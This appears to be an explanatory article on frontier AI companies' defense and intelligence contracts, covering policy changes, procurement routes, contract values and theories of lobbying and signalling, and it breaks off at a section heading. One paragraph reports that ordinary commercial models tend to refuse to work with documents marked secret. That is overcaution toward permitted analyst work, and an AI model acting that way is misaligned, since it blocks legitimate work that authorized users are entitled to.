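# National security contracts and AI developers' influence on government

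## How AI developers became suppliers to defense and intelligence agencies

Since 2024, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier developers, have sold them to military and intelligence agencies, mainly in the United States. The four most prominent suppliers are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, which makes Gemini; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok. Their main products are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions, summarize documents and write code. Newer versions also work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

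The biggest customer is the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which the executive branch has called the Department of War since September 2025. Some defenders of these sales argue that the officials who make security policy listen to suppliers on AI safety. Critics reply that a supplier comes to share the state's priorities, or at least stops objecting to them. The disagreement became a public fight in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude and the Pentagon moved to exclude the company as a security risk. The sales had begun about two years earlier, and much of the business depended on rules that the companies had only recently rewritten.

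### The rules that kept the military out

A usage policy lists what a developer's customers may not do with its models. The developer alone writes and enforces the policy, and can change it at any time. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company could throttle, suspend or terminate the access of a customer who broke the rules. Anthropic called its policy "a living document" in its *Usage policy update*. At the start of 2024, developers' usage policies and similar public pledges ruled out most military work.

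OpenAI moved first. Until January 2024, it banned "military and warfare" use outright, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The new policy dropped those words but still banned using the models to harm people or develop weapons. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI wanted a few broad principles that users could easily remember, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was already developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In effect, the change let armies buy ChatGPT for uses that weren't banned, such as paperwork.

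Anthropic made a narrower change in June 2024. It kept its general usage policy and wrote exceptions into its contracts with selected agencies, as it explained in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. The exceptions allowed legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to uncover human trafficking or covert influence campaigns, or to warn of military activity early enough for diplomats to act. Bans on designing or using weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations stayed in force. Anthropic said the general policy got in the way of beneficial work by agencies with their own missions and legal powers. The current *Usage Policy* still allows such exceptions if Anthropic judges the contractual limits and safeguards adequate. The public therefore cannot tell from the policy what a particular agency may do.

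Meta followed in November 2024 by exempting US agencies and their contractors from its ban on military use of its Llama models. Anyone can download and run Llama because Meta publishes its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Maginative's *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models* treated the move as part of a wider rush by AI vendors toward defense customers. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, cited competition with China, arguing that if open models were going to spread around the world, it was better for the United States that they be American.

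Google's position on military work changed the most. The company took part in Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to bring AI into military work. After employees protested and some resigned, Google said in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract. It then published a set of principles promising not to build weapons or certain kinds of surveillance technology, but it removed that promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that a global competition for AI leadership was under way and that democracies should lead it, working with companies that share their values.

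OpenAI cited clarity and useful projects as its reasons, while Meta and Google cited rivalry between states. None of the three gave a voice in safety policy as a motive, although defenders of such contracts now make that argument. Anthropic came closest to it. Its June 2024 announcement ended with the company's work on government testing of AI, including early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Britain's AI Safety Institute. But Anthropic did not claim that selling to intelligence agencies would help with the testing.

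### Who buys, and how a model reaches them

The Pentagon buys AI for the armed services and its own offices, while the intelligence agencies buy it mainly for analysis. The Energy Department's national laboratories, some of which design and maintain US nuclear weapons, are a third market. OpenAI (2025) reported that it was deploying models at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Livermore also gave more than 10,000 scientists and other staff access to Claude in July 2025, for research that Anthropic said covered nuclear deterrence, energy security and materials science. The remaining buyers are civilian agencies such as NASA, the Treasury and the National Institutes of Health.

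Defense and intelligence agencies can't simply paste their files into a website, because someone has to run the model on computers the government has approved for that data. For much of this work, that means classified networks, which hold agencies' secrets and are cut off from the public internet. The Pentagon grades cloud services by Impact Level. Level 6 covers information up to "secret", one step below top secret, as *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS* explains. Officials use Level 7 as a label for systems above that.

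Approval takes time, so the developers first reached the agencies through companies that already had it. In June 2024 Anthropic put two Claude models into the online marketplace that Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs for the intelligence agencies. OpenAI relied on Microsoft, whose Azure cloud won approval to offer OpenAI's models at the highest classification level some months before mid-2025, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). Google was better placed because it has its own cloud business. TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* noted that Google's isolated systems held authorizations for Level 6 and top secret.

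An integrator goes further than a cloud host by building the model into a larger product that the agency already uses. On November 7, 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced such an arrangement with AWS. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, spy agencies and businesses, made Claude a component of its AI Platform in a Level 6 environment that AWS supported. Officials could use it there to search large bodies of data for patterns and to review documents. Palantir called itself the first industry partner to bring Claude into classified environments. Its pitch relied on a commercial example, an American insurer that had used 78 Claude-based agents to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had also partnered with Anduril, a weapons and drone company, agreeing to deploy AI for "national security missions", a phrase quoted in Newsio's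 *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract* (2025).

Working through integrators let AI developers enter the market quickly, but they gave up some control. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that a developer inside an integrator's platform has different leverage from one that deals with the Pentagon directly. The integrator holds the government contract, while the developer has a separate commercial agreement with the integrator. The rules on use may be spread across both agreements.

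By mid-2025 the Pentagon was also signing with the developers themselves, through its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which it had created in 2022 by merging several AI efforts. OpenAI received its award on June 16, 2025. On July 14 CDAO (2025) announced the complete group of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. xAI does not appear in the Department of Defense's official list of that day's awards, *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025). The third recipient listed is AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco, evidently the company through which xAI signed. At the time, xAI was two years old and its chatbot had just made news by praising Hitler. Its owner had spent months cutting other companies' federal contracts, according to *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025).

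All four signed prototype other transaction agreements. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* (2025) describes these as a flexible but binding way to pay for research and prototypes without all the regulations of an ordinary contract. Those regulations supply default terms for matters such as disputes and termination. Without them, Tillipman notes, the two sides have only the protections they negotiate. A successful prototype can also lead to a production contract without a new competition, which makes even a small first award valuable.

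The Pentagon and the companies described the work somewhat differently. The Pentagon's notices referred to "warfighting and enterprise domains", while OpenAI's announcement focused on health care for service members, acquisition data and cyber defense. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that the company's policies still prohibited developing or using weapons with its models (*‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, 2025). The contracts were not public until The Intercept sued for them and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. They cover prototypes for uses including warfighting, automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence. They also commit the companies to advise the Pentagon by briefing officials and commenting on its AI strategy.

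In June 2025, Anthropic released Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers only. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), the models "refuse less" when they handle classified information. Ordinary commercial models tend to refuse to work with documents marked secret, which makes them of little use to analysts who handle such documents all day. Anthropic also advertised a better grasp of intelligence documents, relevant languages and dialects, and cybersecurity data, and said that Claude Gov had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that it could run in top secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

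Axios' *Scoop* (2025), which relied on one unnamed source, reported in October that Anthropic planned to loosen its limits again and let agencies conduct cyber operations with Claude Gov as long as a human stayed in the loop. Until then, agencies had used it for tasks like threat analysis. Under the plan, Claude would also make recommendations about foreign intelligence in addition to analyzing it, and would produce war games and training material for officers. Agencies would get test environments to try out future uses. The source said Anthropic could now allow such uses safely because its models had become more capable and reliable. Sixteen months earlier, the exception had covered only intelligence analysis. Anthropic was evidently willing to loosen some terms for this customer, though it refused to loosen others a few months later.

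Civilian agencies got a much simpler deal. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of the whole federal government, negotiated nominal prices. On August 12, 2025, GSA (2025) announced that all three branches of government could have Claude for $1. OpenAI had made a similar $1 offer for ChatGPT days before. On August 21, GSA (2025) announced "Gemini for Government", and the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s GSA seals major Google contract offering Gemini AI to agencies* gave its price as $0.47. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* reported that in September xAI offered a lower price and a longer term than any other company, along with help from its own engineers.

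Companies don't make money on a 47-cent license. The Grok agreement suggests they plan to make it on upgrades. In it, GSA described an "upgrade path" to enterprise subscriptions that meet federal and Pentagon security standards and offer more features and higher usage limits. The cheap version gets civil servants used to the tool, and the company can hope to charge for the version that handles sensitive data.

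The last route of this period was the Pentagon's own platform. By July 2025 the department was already offering a choice of models through an Army "workspace" and through data systems such as the Maven Smart System, a descendant of the project that Google had left in 2018. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a single site where the department's staff could use commercial models for unclassified work such as research, formatting documents and analyzing images and video. Gemini was the first model on it, and the Pentagon arranged to add others. A shared platform makes suppliers easier to swap, because a user who dislikes one model, or a department that has fallen out with its maker, can switch to another.

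### What the contracts were worth

The $200 million reported in 2025 headlines for each contract is a ceiling, the most that the Pentagon may spend under the agreement. The obligation, which is the amount it has legally committed, was far smaller. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's obligation at the time of award as $1,999,998, and the July notice lists the same amount for each of the other three companies. Together, the four companies had ceilings of $800 million and obligations of about $8 million, or 1 percent of the total ceiling.

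The public record so far does not support Breaking Defense's view that the OpenAI award was more solid than most. The publication reasoned that the award was due to finish in about a year, while big Pentagon technology contracts often run for many years and guarantee only a small part of the advertised sum. But HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal awards, still listed the Pentagon's total obligation to OpenAI as about $2.0 million when it was last modified in March 2026. An amendment had extended the award by a year, to June 2027, and raised its value by one dollar.

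A less famous contract committed more money. In October 2025, US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, gave OpenAI a one-year agreement for "AI platform training". HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* lists its value as $3.5 million, all obligated.

The true total may well be higher. Later versions of the four prototype agreements added items to what the Pentagon was buying, but the government blacked out the descriptions before releasing the documents to The Intercept. Any payments from Palantir or Amazon to Anthropic for government use of Claude would be between companies and would not appear in award notices. Still, the visible sums are small compared with the developers' other income. OpenAI claimed annual recurring revenue of $10 billion in June 2025, so the $200 million ceiling was 2 percent of that and the committed part 0.02 percent.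 Payments this small can hardly have given the government leverage over the companies in 2025. If the contracts did give it leverage, the hope of later business is a more likely source. Breaking Defense noted that OpenAI used the award to launch a government initiative, clearly with further contracts in mind.

AI developers could hope to earn large sums from federal contracts. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, using data from Leadership Connect, reports that obligated federal spending on AI rose from $675 million to $7.2 billion between 2024 and 2026. The contracts' potential value rose faster, growing twentyfold from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. As a result, the share of potential value that the government had committed to spend fell from roughly 15 percent to 8 percent.

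The table sets out the main deals of 2024 and 2025 by date.

| Date | Buyer | Route | Ceiling or price | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Intelligence agencies | Cloud marketplace (Amazon) | Not announced | Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet |
| November 2024 | Defense and intelligence agencies | Integrator (Palantir, with Amazon) | Not announced | Claude 3 and 3.5 models |
| June 2025 | National security agencies | Model built for government | Not announced | Claude Gov |
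| June 16, 2025 | Pentagon (CDAO) | Direct prototype agreement | $200 million ceiling; $1,999,998 committed | Prototypes from OpenAI |
| July 2025 | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Laboratory-wide access | Not announced | Claude |
| July 14, 2025 | Pentagon (CDAO) | Direct prototype agreements | $200 million ceiling each; $1,999,998 each committed | Prototypes from Anthropic, Google and xAI |
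| August 12, 2025 | All three branches of government | GSA agreement | $1 | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government |
| August 21, 2025 | Federal agencies | GSA agreement | $0.47 | Gemini for Government |
| September 2025 | Federal agencies | GSA agreement | Lowest GSA price to that date | Grok |
| October 2025 | US Cyber Command | Direct prototype agreement | $3.5 million, all committed | AI platform training from OpenAI |
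| December 2025 | Pentagon | Shared platform (GenAI.mil) | Not announced | Gemini, with other models to follow |

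## Access, a hearing, influence and independence

Debate over these contracts is less about the payments, which have been small so far, than about what else a supplier gains or loses, above all its standing with the officials who make security policy. People often use "access", "influence" and "a seat at the table" interchangeably for that standing, but a company can have one without the others.

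### What the words mean

Access is contact with officials, whether or not they listen. A developer gets a hearing when officials with the power to decide a matter consider what it says about it. It has influence when officials decide differently than they would have without the developer. One side has leverage when it can win terms because its withdrawal would harm the other. A developer has independence when it can criticize, refuse or leave without facing a loss large enough to deter it.

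A hypothetical company sells the Pentagon a model that picks out military vehicles in drone footage. Its engineers discover that at night the model sometimes mistakes buses for troop carriers. They meet every week with the program office, which manages the contract. The office handles delivery dates and invoices but has no say over when commanders may rely on the model. When the engineers mention the buses, someone takes a note, but the company has access without a hearing because nobody with authority over night use ever learns of the problem.

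Suppose instead that the company reaches the officials who write the rules. They read the test results, ask good questions and decide to allow night use anyway, perhaps because tired human analysts make even more mistakes. The company has had a hearing, but it hasn't influenced the decision.

Or suppose the officials had drafted a ban on night use before the company called. They issue the ban and publicly thank the company. The company may believe that it changed the policy, but the officials would have issued the same ban without the call.

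In a final version, the company keeps quiet about the buses because its contract comes up for renewal in the spring. It lacks independence on this matter, even if the contract lets it say whatever it likes. Outsiders would have trouble spotting this, since a company that saw no problem would also be quiet.

Leverage can change a decision without changing anyone's mind. If no other model could read the footage, the company could threaten to withdraw its model and might get a ban on night use from officials who still thought the ban was silly. The same threat would have little effect if three rivals could replace the company. A supplier can also reduce its own leverage. During the 2026 dispute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a "smooth transition to another provider" if the Pentagon dropped the company, according to *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*.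 The offer protected military users, but it also made it easier for the Pentagon to drop Anthropic.

Some political scientists define influence more narrowly. John Wright, quoted in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006), held that access becomes influence when legislators adjust their beliefs because of what lobbyists tell them. This definition leaves out threats and also practical help, which matters a good deal.

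### The argument for supplying

The claim that contracts give safety a voice in government needs five premises:

1. A contract brings the developer into contact with people who make policy.
2. That contact brings a hearing on safety.
3. The hearing changes policy for the better.
4. The developer stays free to tell officials things they don't want to hear.
5. The gain outweighs the harm of supplying the models.

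Companies seldom state the whole argument. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI called for "deep collaboration between AI efforts and the democratic process". It expected a planned Pentagon working group of AI developers, cloud providers and officials to be "an important forum for ongoing dialogue". These statements cover the first two premises. OpenAI also gave reasons for the agreement that had little to do with having a voice, starting with its view that the US military needed strong AI models.

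Earlier, one factor in how Anthropic tailored its restrictions for a government agency was "the extent of the agency’s willingness to engage in ongoing dialogue", according to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*. An agency that wanted looser limits therefore had a reason to keep talking to the company. In online debate about the November 2024 Palantir deal, some people who worried about catastrophic AI risks similarly argued that the US government was too important to ignore and that nobody could realistically keep it from using AI.

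The first premise holds only if a contract gives the developer contact with officials that it would not otherwise have had. Large AI companies can brief officials without selling them anything. If a developer sells through an integrator, as Anthropic did with Palantir, the integrator may attend the meetings instead.

Defenders say the least about the fourth premise, although the second and third depend on it, because officials can't consider a warning that the developer decided not to give. The fifth premise depends partly on whether another company would have supplied a similar model anyway.

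Suppose someone gives each of the argument's first four premises a 70 percent chance of being true if the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is then 24 percent. That might still justify a contract if the policy at stake was important and the work was fairly harmless, such as formatting documents. It would be a poor justification for work the developer considered dangerous.

### The argument against

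The opposing argument is shorter:

1. Supplying the state makes the developer depend on it.
2. Dependence lets the state set the terms.
3. The developer then adapts what it does and says.

A developer may depend on the government for more than payments. It may have hired staff for government work or promised investors that this work will grow, and it may fear what the government could do to it if offended. The government also depends on developers, because it relies on AI models that it "cannot replicate", as Nguyen writes in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (2026). The second premise holds only if the developer is the more dependent side, at least on the terms in dispute.

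A company can adapt without lying, by redefining safety or by talking mainly about dangers that don't embarrass its customer. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, has alleged both. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI technologists of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace established safety methods and terms with vague alternatives that speed up military adoption while lowering safety thresholds. It argues that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, should meet the same kind of assurance standards as other safety-critical and defense systems.

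Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argued in *Mind the Gap* that debate about the dangers of AI models had concentrated on whether they could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and had paid too little attention to their present military uses in intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and finding targets. A developer could sincerely campaign against the weapons risk while selling products for these military uses.

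A critic of the Palantir deal made a related complaint in a comment included in *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*. The critic wrote that Anthropic apparently took AI safety to mean preventing unintended harm, not harm that a customer intended. The critic also doubted that the company could enforce its limits on Amazon hardware "that you don’t control and can’t inspect".

*Mind the Gap* appeared in October 2024 and the paper on safety revisionism in April 2025, both before the Pentagon's four large awards in summer 2025. If developers had already narrowed their idea of safety when these papers appeared, dependence on those awards can't be the reason. They may have changed their language in the hope of winning contracts, or they may have believed what they said.

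AI Now's criticism also partly differs from the opposing argument. Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, said in a statement published by the institute that AI labs and technologists were leading the push to adopt military AI and putting life-or-death decisions "in the hands of those with little public accountability". On her account, the developers have plenty of influence and use it to lower safety standards. The third premise of the access argument therefore needs the words "for the better", because a company could change policy a great deal and make it worse.

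Much of both arguments could be true. A developer might win a useful safety rule in its first year as a supplier while dependence grew slowly. The arguments conflict directly over whether the developer stays free to speak, and three theories from political science and economics help to show what might happen to that freedom.

### Helping officials who already agree

Two older theories treat lobbying as trade or as persuasion. In the first, interest groups give politicians something they want, such as campaign money, in return for votes. In the second, groups try to change legislators' minds by giving them information they lack. Hall and Deardorff thought both theories fitted the facts badly. If lobbyists were buying votes or persuading people, they ought to spend their time on undecided legislators, but studies kept finding that they spent most of it with their allies. The prices also seemed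 oddly low. One estimate implied that farm groups had bought votes on US farm bills with extra contributions of only $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990.

They propose instead that lobbyists mostly give free help to legislators who already share the lobbyists' goal. A legislator has limited time and staff and cares about several issues, while a lobbyist specializes in a few. The lobbyist supplies analysis, draft speeches and news of opponents' plans. This help lets the legislator's office get more done without changing the legislator's aims.

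How much good this help does depends on how the recipient already divides its time. Suppose a Pentagon office has 100 hours of staff time a week and spends 10 on safety testing and 90 on deployment. An AI developer does work that saves the office 20 hours. If the office keeps its priorities, testing gets 2 of those hours and deployment gets 18. In an office that already spends 60 hours on testing, the same help adds 12 hours of testing. Hall and Deardorff call this a simple grant. They think lobbying usually works more like a matching grant, in which the helper contributes more when the recipient puts more of its own time into the shared goal, which can draw staff away from other work.

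Which goal the developer matches is therefore important. OpenAI promised the Pentagon engineers to help the government use its models and safety researchers who would stay involved. An office that mainly wants rapid deployment will make more use of the engineers. An office that wants better testing could benefit from the researchers, and this might even rescue the company in the third invented case. Officials had already drafted the ban on night use, but the company's test data might help them finish it sooner or defend it against commanders who wanted it dropped.

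The theory also raises a problem for the first premise of the access argument. Hall and Deardorff point out that think tanks and public interest groups often get access to legislators despite having little money or electoral support to offer. These groups have useful expertise and share some legislators' goals. If the same is true of AI policy, a developer could get meetings on safety without a contract by being helpful and well informed.

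Hall and Deardorff wrote about members of Congress, who don't work under orders and budgets as Pentagon officials do. Hall and Miler extended the idea to oversight of government agencies. They argue that lobbyists help sympathetic legislators intervene in an agency's decisions. Because intervening takes effort, the agency can infer that ignoring the legislator could lead to damaging investigations or sanctions. A developer that failed to persuade the Pentagon might therefore do better by helping a member of Congress who shares its concerns.

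### Warnings and refusals

Some safety information is new to officials because the developer has tested the model and they haven't. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and that nobody can check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such messages can convey when the sender and receiver want different things. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, repaired the proof of the main theorem, which still holds.

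They conclude that the sender can be believed only about rough categories. As an example, the risk of some military use could lie anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. An official chooses how strictly to limit that use, also from 0 to 1, and wants the limit to match the risk. The developer, who is the sender, knows the true risk but worries about its reputation, so it always wants the limit to be 0.1 above the risk. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the chosen limit and the one it wants.

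If the official believed exact figures, the developer would add 0.1 to each one. The official knows this, so exact figures are not credible. At most two messages can be credible, "low" for risks below 0.3 and "high" for risks above it. The official responds to "low" with a limit of 0.15 and to "high" with a limit of 0.65, the middle of each range. At a risk of exactly 0.3, the developer would like a limit of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it gains nothing by using the wrong word. If the limits the two sides want differ by only 0.02, five messages can be credible. If they differ by 0.25 or more, the official learns nothing from what the developer says.

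This gives the access argument some support. If working together brings the two sides' aims closer, officials can learn more from what the developer tells them. But the developer's aims may be the ones that change. If it comes to accept the Pentagon's tolerance for risk, it may still report its test results faithfully but stop asking for stricter rules.

A message can be more convincing when it costs something. Suppose an official gives a 30 percent chance to "this model is unsafe for this use". The developer then issues a free warning. The official thinks it would do so with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.6 if it were false, since warnings are a cheap way to avoid blame later. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

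(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69, or about 39 percent.

Suppose the developer then refuses to supply the model for that use and loses money as a result. The official thinks the developer would refuse with probability 0.8 if its claim were true and 0.1 if it were false. The refusal therefore raises the official's estimate of the chance of danger from 30 percent to 0.24 / 0.31, or about 77 percent. If the official restricts a use only when that chance is above 50 percent, the warning alone gets a hearing but has no influence, and the refusal leads the official to restrict the use.

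The table adds two variations, also with invented numbers. Each row starts from the same 30 percent.

| What the developer may do | Chance if unsafe | Chance if safe | Official's estimate if it happens | Official's estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a free warning | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Make a costly refusal | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| Make a refusal that might be political | 80% | 50% | 41% | 15% |
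| Issue a warning despite fear of losing the account | 50% | 5% | 81% | 18% |

Even a costly refusal is persuasive only if officials think the developer would rarely refuse a safe use. In the third row, they suspect that the developer might be seeking publicity or making a political point, so they learn hardly more from the refusal than they would from a warning that costs the developer nothing.

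The last row complicates both arguments. A dependent supplier that is afraid of losing its account hardly ever raises a false alarm, so officials should take its warnings very seriously. But it also fails to mention half of the real dangers. An official who doesn't know that the supplier is afraid may treat its silence like that of a company that warns freely, and put the danger at 10 percent when 18 percent would be right.

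Farrell and Rabin suspected that most information sharing happens without the costly signals that economists like to study. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) examines an intermediate case, in which senders can talk freely but also send a second message that is costly to falsify. A developer might, for example, submit signed test results and face penalties if they turned out to be wrong. As the cost of misreporting falls toward zero, Kartik's model comes close to ordinary cheap talk.

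### Leaving and speaking up

Refusing one use is a limited form of leaving. The economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) compared two ways that people respond when an organization gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave. Hirschman later wrote that the book had treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice, except where loyalty was present, and voice as typically requiring time, effort and perhaps money.

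An AI developer with a defense contract may find it easier to complain than to leave. Its staff already talk to officials, so one more private complaint takes little effort, while leaving could mean losing the contract and the chance of later ones. The developer will probably complain in private and stay, and officials who expect it to stay have less reason to act on the complaint.

Leaving also has a drawback, because it can remove the people most likely to complain. In Hirschman's example, the most demanding parents move their children from public to private schools, and public school officials may welcome the drop in complaints. Similarly, the Pentagon might hear fewer objections after its most safety-minded supplier left. This is probably the best reason for a worried developer to stay.

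*Taking Voice Seriously*, a reply to Hirschman written half a century later, argues that leaders should respond to unhappy members when those members can leave easily and when they can't leave at all. Members who can't leave have good reason to organize and explain what needs fixing. The problem arises when leaving is possible but difficult. A company with one defense contract among many customers can leave fairly easily, but one that has built a whole division around government work may find itself in this intermediate position.

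James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, while the United States was being drawn into the Vietnam War. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) called one reason for officials' silence the "effectiveness" trap. An official who disagreed with a policy would give way on today's issue in order to be "effective" on later ones, and would reason that resigning meant giving up even a small chance of doing good. The same reasoning applies to each later issue, so the official may never speak up.

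Officials who did speak could still have little effect. George Ball, a senior diplomat, expressed doubts about the war and became the administration's devil's advocate. His colleagues occasionally invited him to make his case, felt that they had given it a full hearing, and kept escalating. Thomson conceded that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. The White House also assigned doubters to public relations, since they were good at calming other doubters. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet, *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

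This is one insider's account of individual officials, who, unlike companies, don't have shareholders, lawyers and other customers to answer to. Still, an AI developer known for caution could be in a similar position. Its private objections might achieve little while its name on the contract reassured the public.

### What would tell the arguments apart

Meetings and friendly statements would be common under either argument, so they don't help much in deciding between the two. It would be more useful to compare suppliers with similar companies and research groups that have no defense contracts. If contracts get suppliers a hearing, they would reach officials who set policy more often than the others do, and would talk to them about safety as well as delivery dates.

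Influence would be clearest if officials adopted a safety measure that they had opposed or ignored before a developer pressed for it. Dated drafts and internal emails would help show whether officials would have adopted it anyway. Evidence that the developer's staff did work the agency couldn't have done would also count as evidence of influence, even if nobody changed their mind.

A developer is independent if it speaks candidly even when that is likely to annoy its customer. The argument that contracts reduce this independence would look weak if suppliers regularly criticized Pentagon policy in public, kept their contracts and went on criticizing. It would look stronger if they dropped limits on use soon after officials demanded it, without new evidence that the uses had become safer, or if they stopped discussing risks they had raised before winning the contracts. Researchers would need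 to check the timing, since a company may change its views for other reasons or adapt before it signs a contract.

Refusals are rarer, but they show how large a loss a developer will accept. Officials' response shows how much they need the developer. If they change the planned use, the developer had influence. If they keep the plan and find another supplier, the developer was independent enough to refuse but lacked the leverage to change the outcome.

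## Whether contracts bring contact with policymakers

The case for supplying the government starts from the claim that a contract puts a developer in contact with policymakers. The Pentagon's prototype agreements guarantee some contact, since the companies have to brief officials. But the officials who buy AI models, the staff who use them and the officials who write the rules mostly work in different offices.

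The CDAO was the buyer in the 2025 awards. A day after the Pentagon announced OpenAI's agreement, one of the office's officials was talking about further "frontier AI" partnerships, DefenseScoop reported. The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, come from the office of the undersecretary for policy, so a developer could brief the CDAO regularly without meeting anyone who can amend them.

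Contracting and policy do overlap at a senior level. Since August 2025 the CDAO has reported to Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. In October 2026 Michael also became one of the leaders of a White House task force on AI. A supplier whose concerns reach Michael has therefore reached someone with a say in national policy.

### Engineers, officers and advisers

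Contact is most frequent at the working level. In 2026, OpenAI promised to provide the Pentagon with engineers and safety researchers who have security clearances. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* lists these staff among the ways OpenAI says it keeps control over safety. They mostly meet the people who use the models. An engineer who sees analysts misread a model's answers can fix the display or retrain the analysts, but has no say over the rules.

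The security clearances may be more useful to a developer than the meetings. A company can't apply for its own clearance to hold classified material. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it and show that the company needs the material for its work. A safety researcher with clearance can see how a model performs on classified tasks. That knowledge makes the researcher's warnings better, if they can be delivered to the right official. The researcher can't publish those warnings, so the developer has to persuade officials privately.

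In March 2026, OpenAI said it expected the Pentagon to convene a working group on new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon's members would come from its "policy and operational communities". On paper, this is the clearest example of a contract leading to this kind of contact. But no public record shows that the group had met by early December, so it can't yet count as evidence that contracts bring contact with policymakers. The plan also wasn't limited to companies with the same contract, because OpenAI referred to the frontier labs in general.

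Contract negotiations also put developers in contact with policymakers. During its talks with the Pentagon, OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI developer and to try to settle the department's dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. These messages probably reached officials who could act on them, since the same officials were deciding how to deal with both companies. The Pentagon went ahead with the designation in March.

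On June 13, 2025, the Army commissioned four current and former technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Andrew Bosworth and Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. The Army wanted their advice on adopting commercial technology and expected about 120 hours of service a year from each. This gave them contact with senior Army leaders, who have more say over policy than a program office does. But their role was to help the Army modernize faster, and officers on duty follow orders, so they were poorly placed to press for limits on the Army's use of AI.

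The Army seems to have chosen people for their technical reputations and willingness to serve. OpenAI received its $200 million award three days after the ceremony, which suggests a connection. But Bosworth got the same commission although Meta was not among the four companies with such awards that summer, and McGrew no longer worked for a company that had one.

Anthropic instead invited former officials to advise the company. In August 2025, six weeks after its Pentagon award, it announced a national security and public sector advisory council. The members included former senators Roy Blunt, a Republican, and Jon Tester, a Democrat; Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defense secretary; and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. Two others, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby, had run the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons and works to stop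 the spread of nuclear weapons to others. Hruby had left that job seven months earlier.

Members of such a council can explain how a department makes decisions, and they know whom to call, but the council itself doesn't put the company in a room with serving officials. A developer can pay for this help with or without a contract. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had recently run the National Security Agency (NSA), on its board in June 2024, a year before its Pentagon award. Anthropic added Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term, to its board in February 2026. The Pentagon moved against the company within weeks, despite any introductions it may have had by then.

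### What an experiment on donors found

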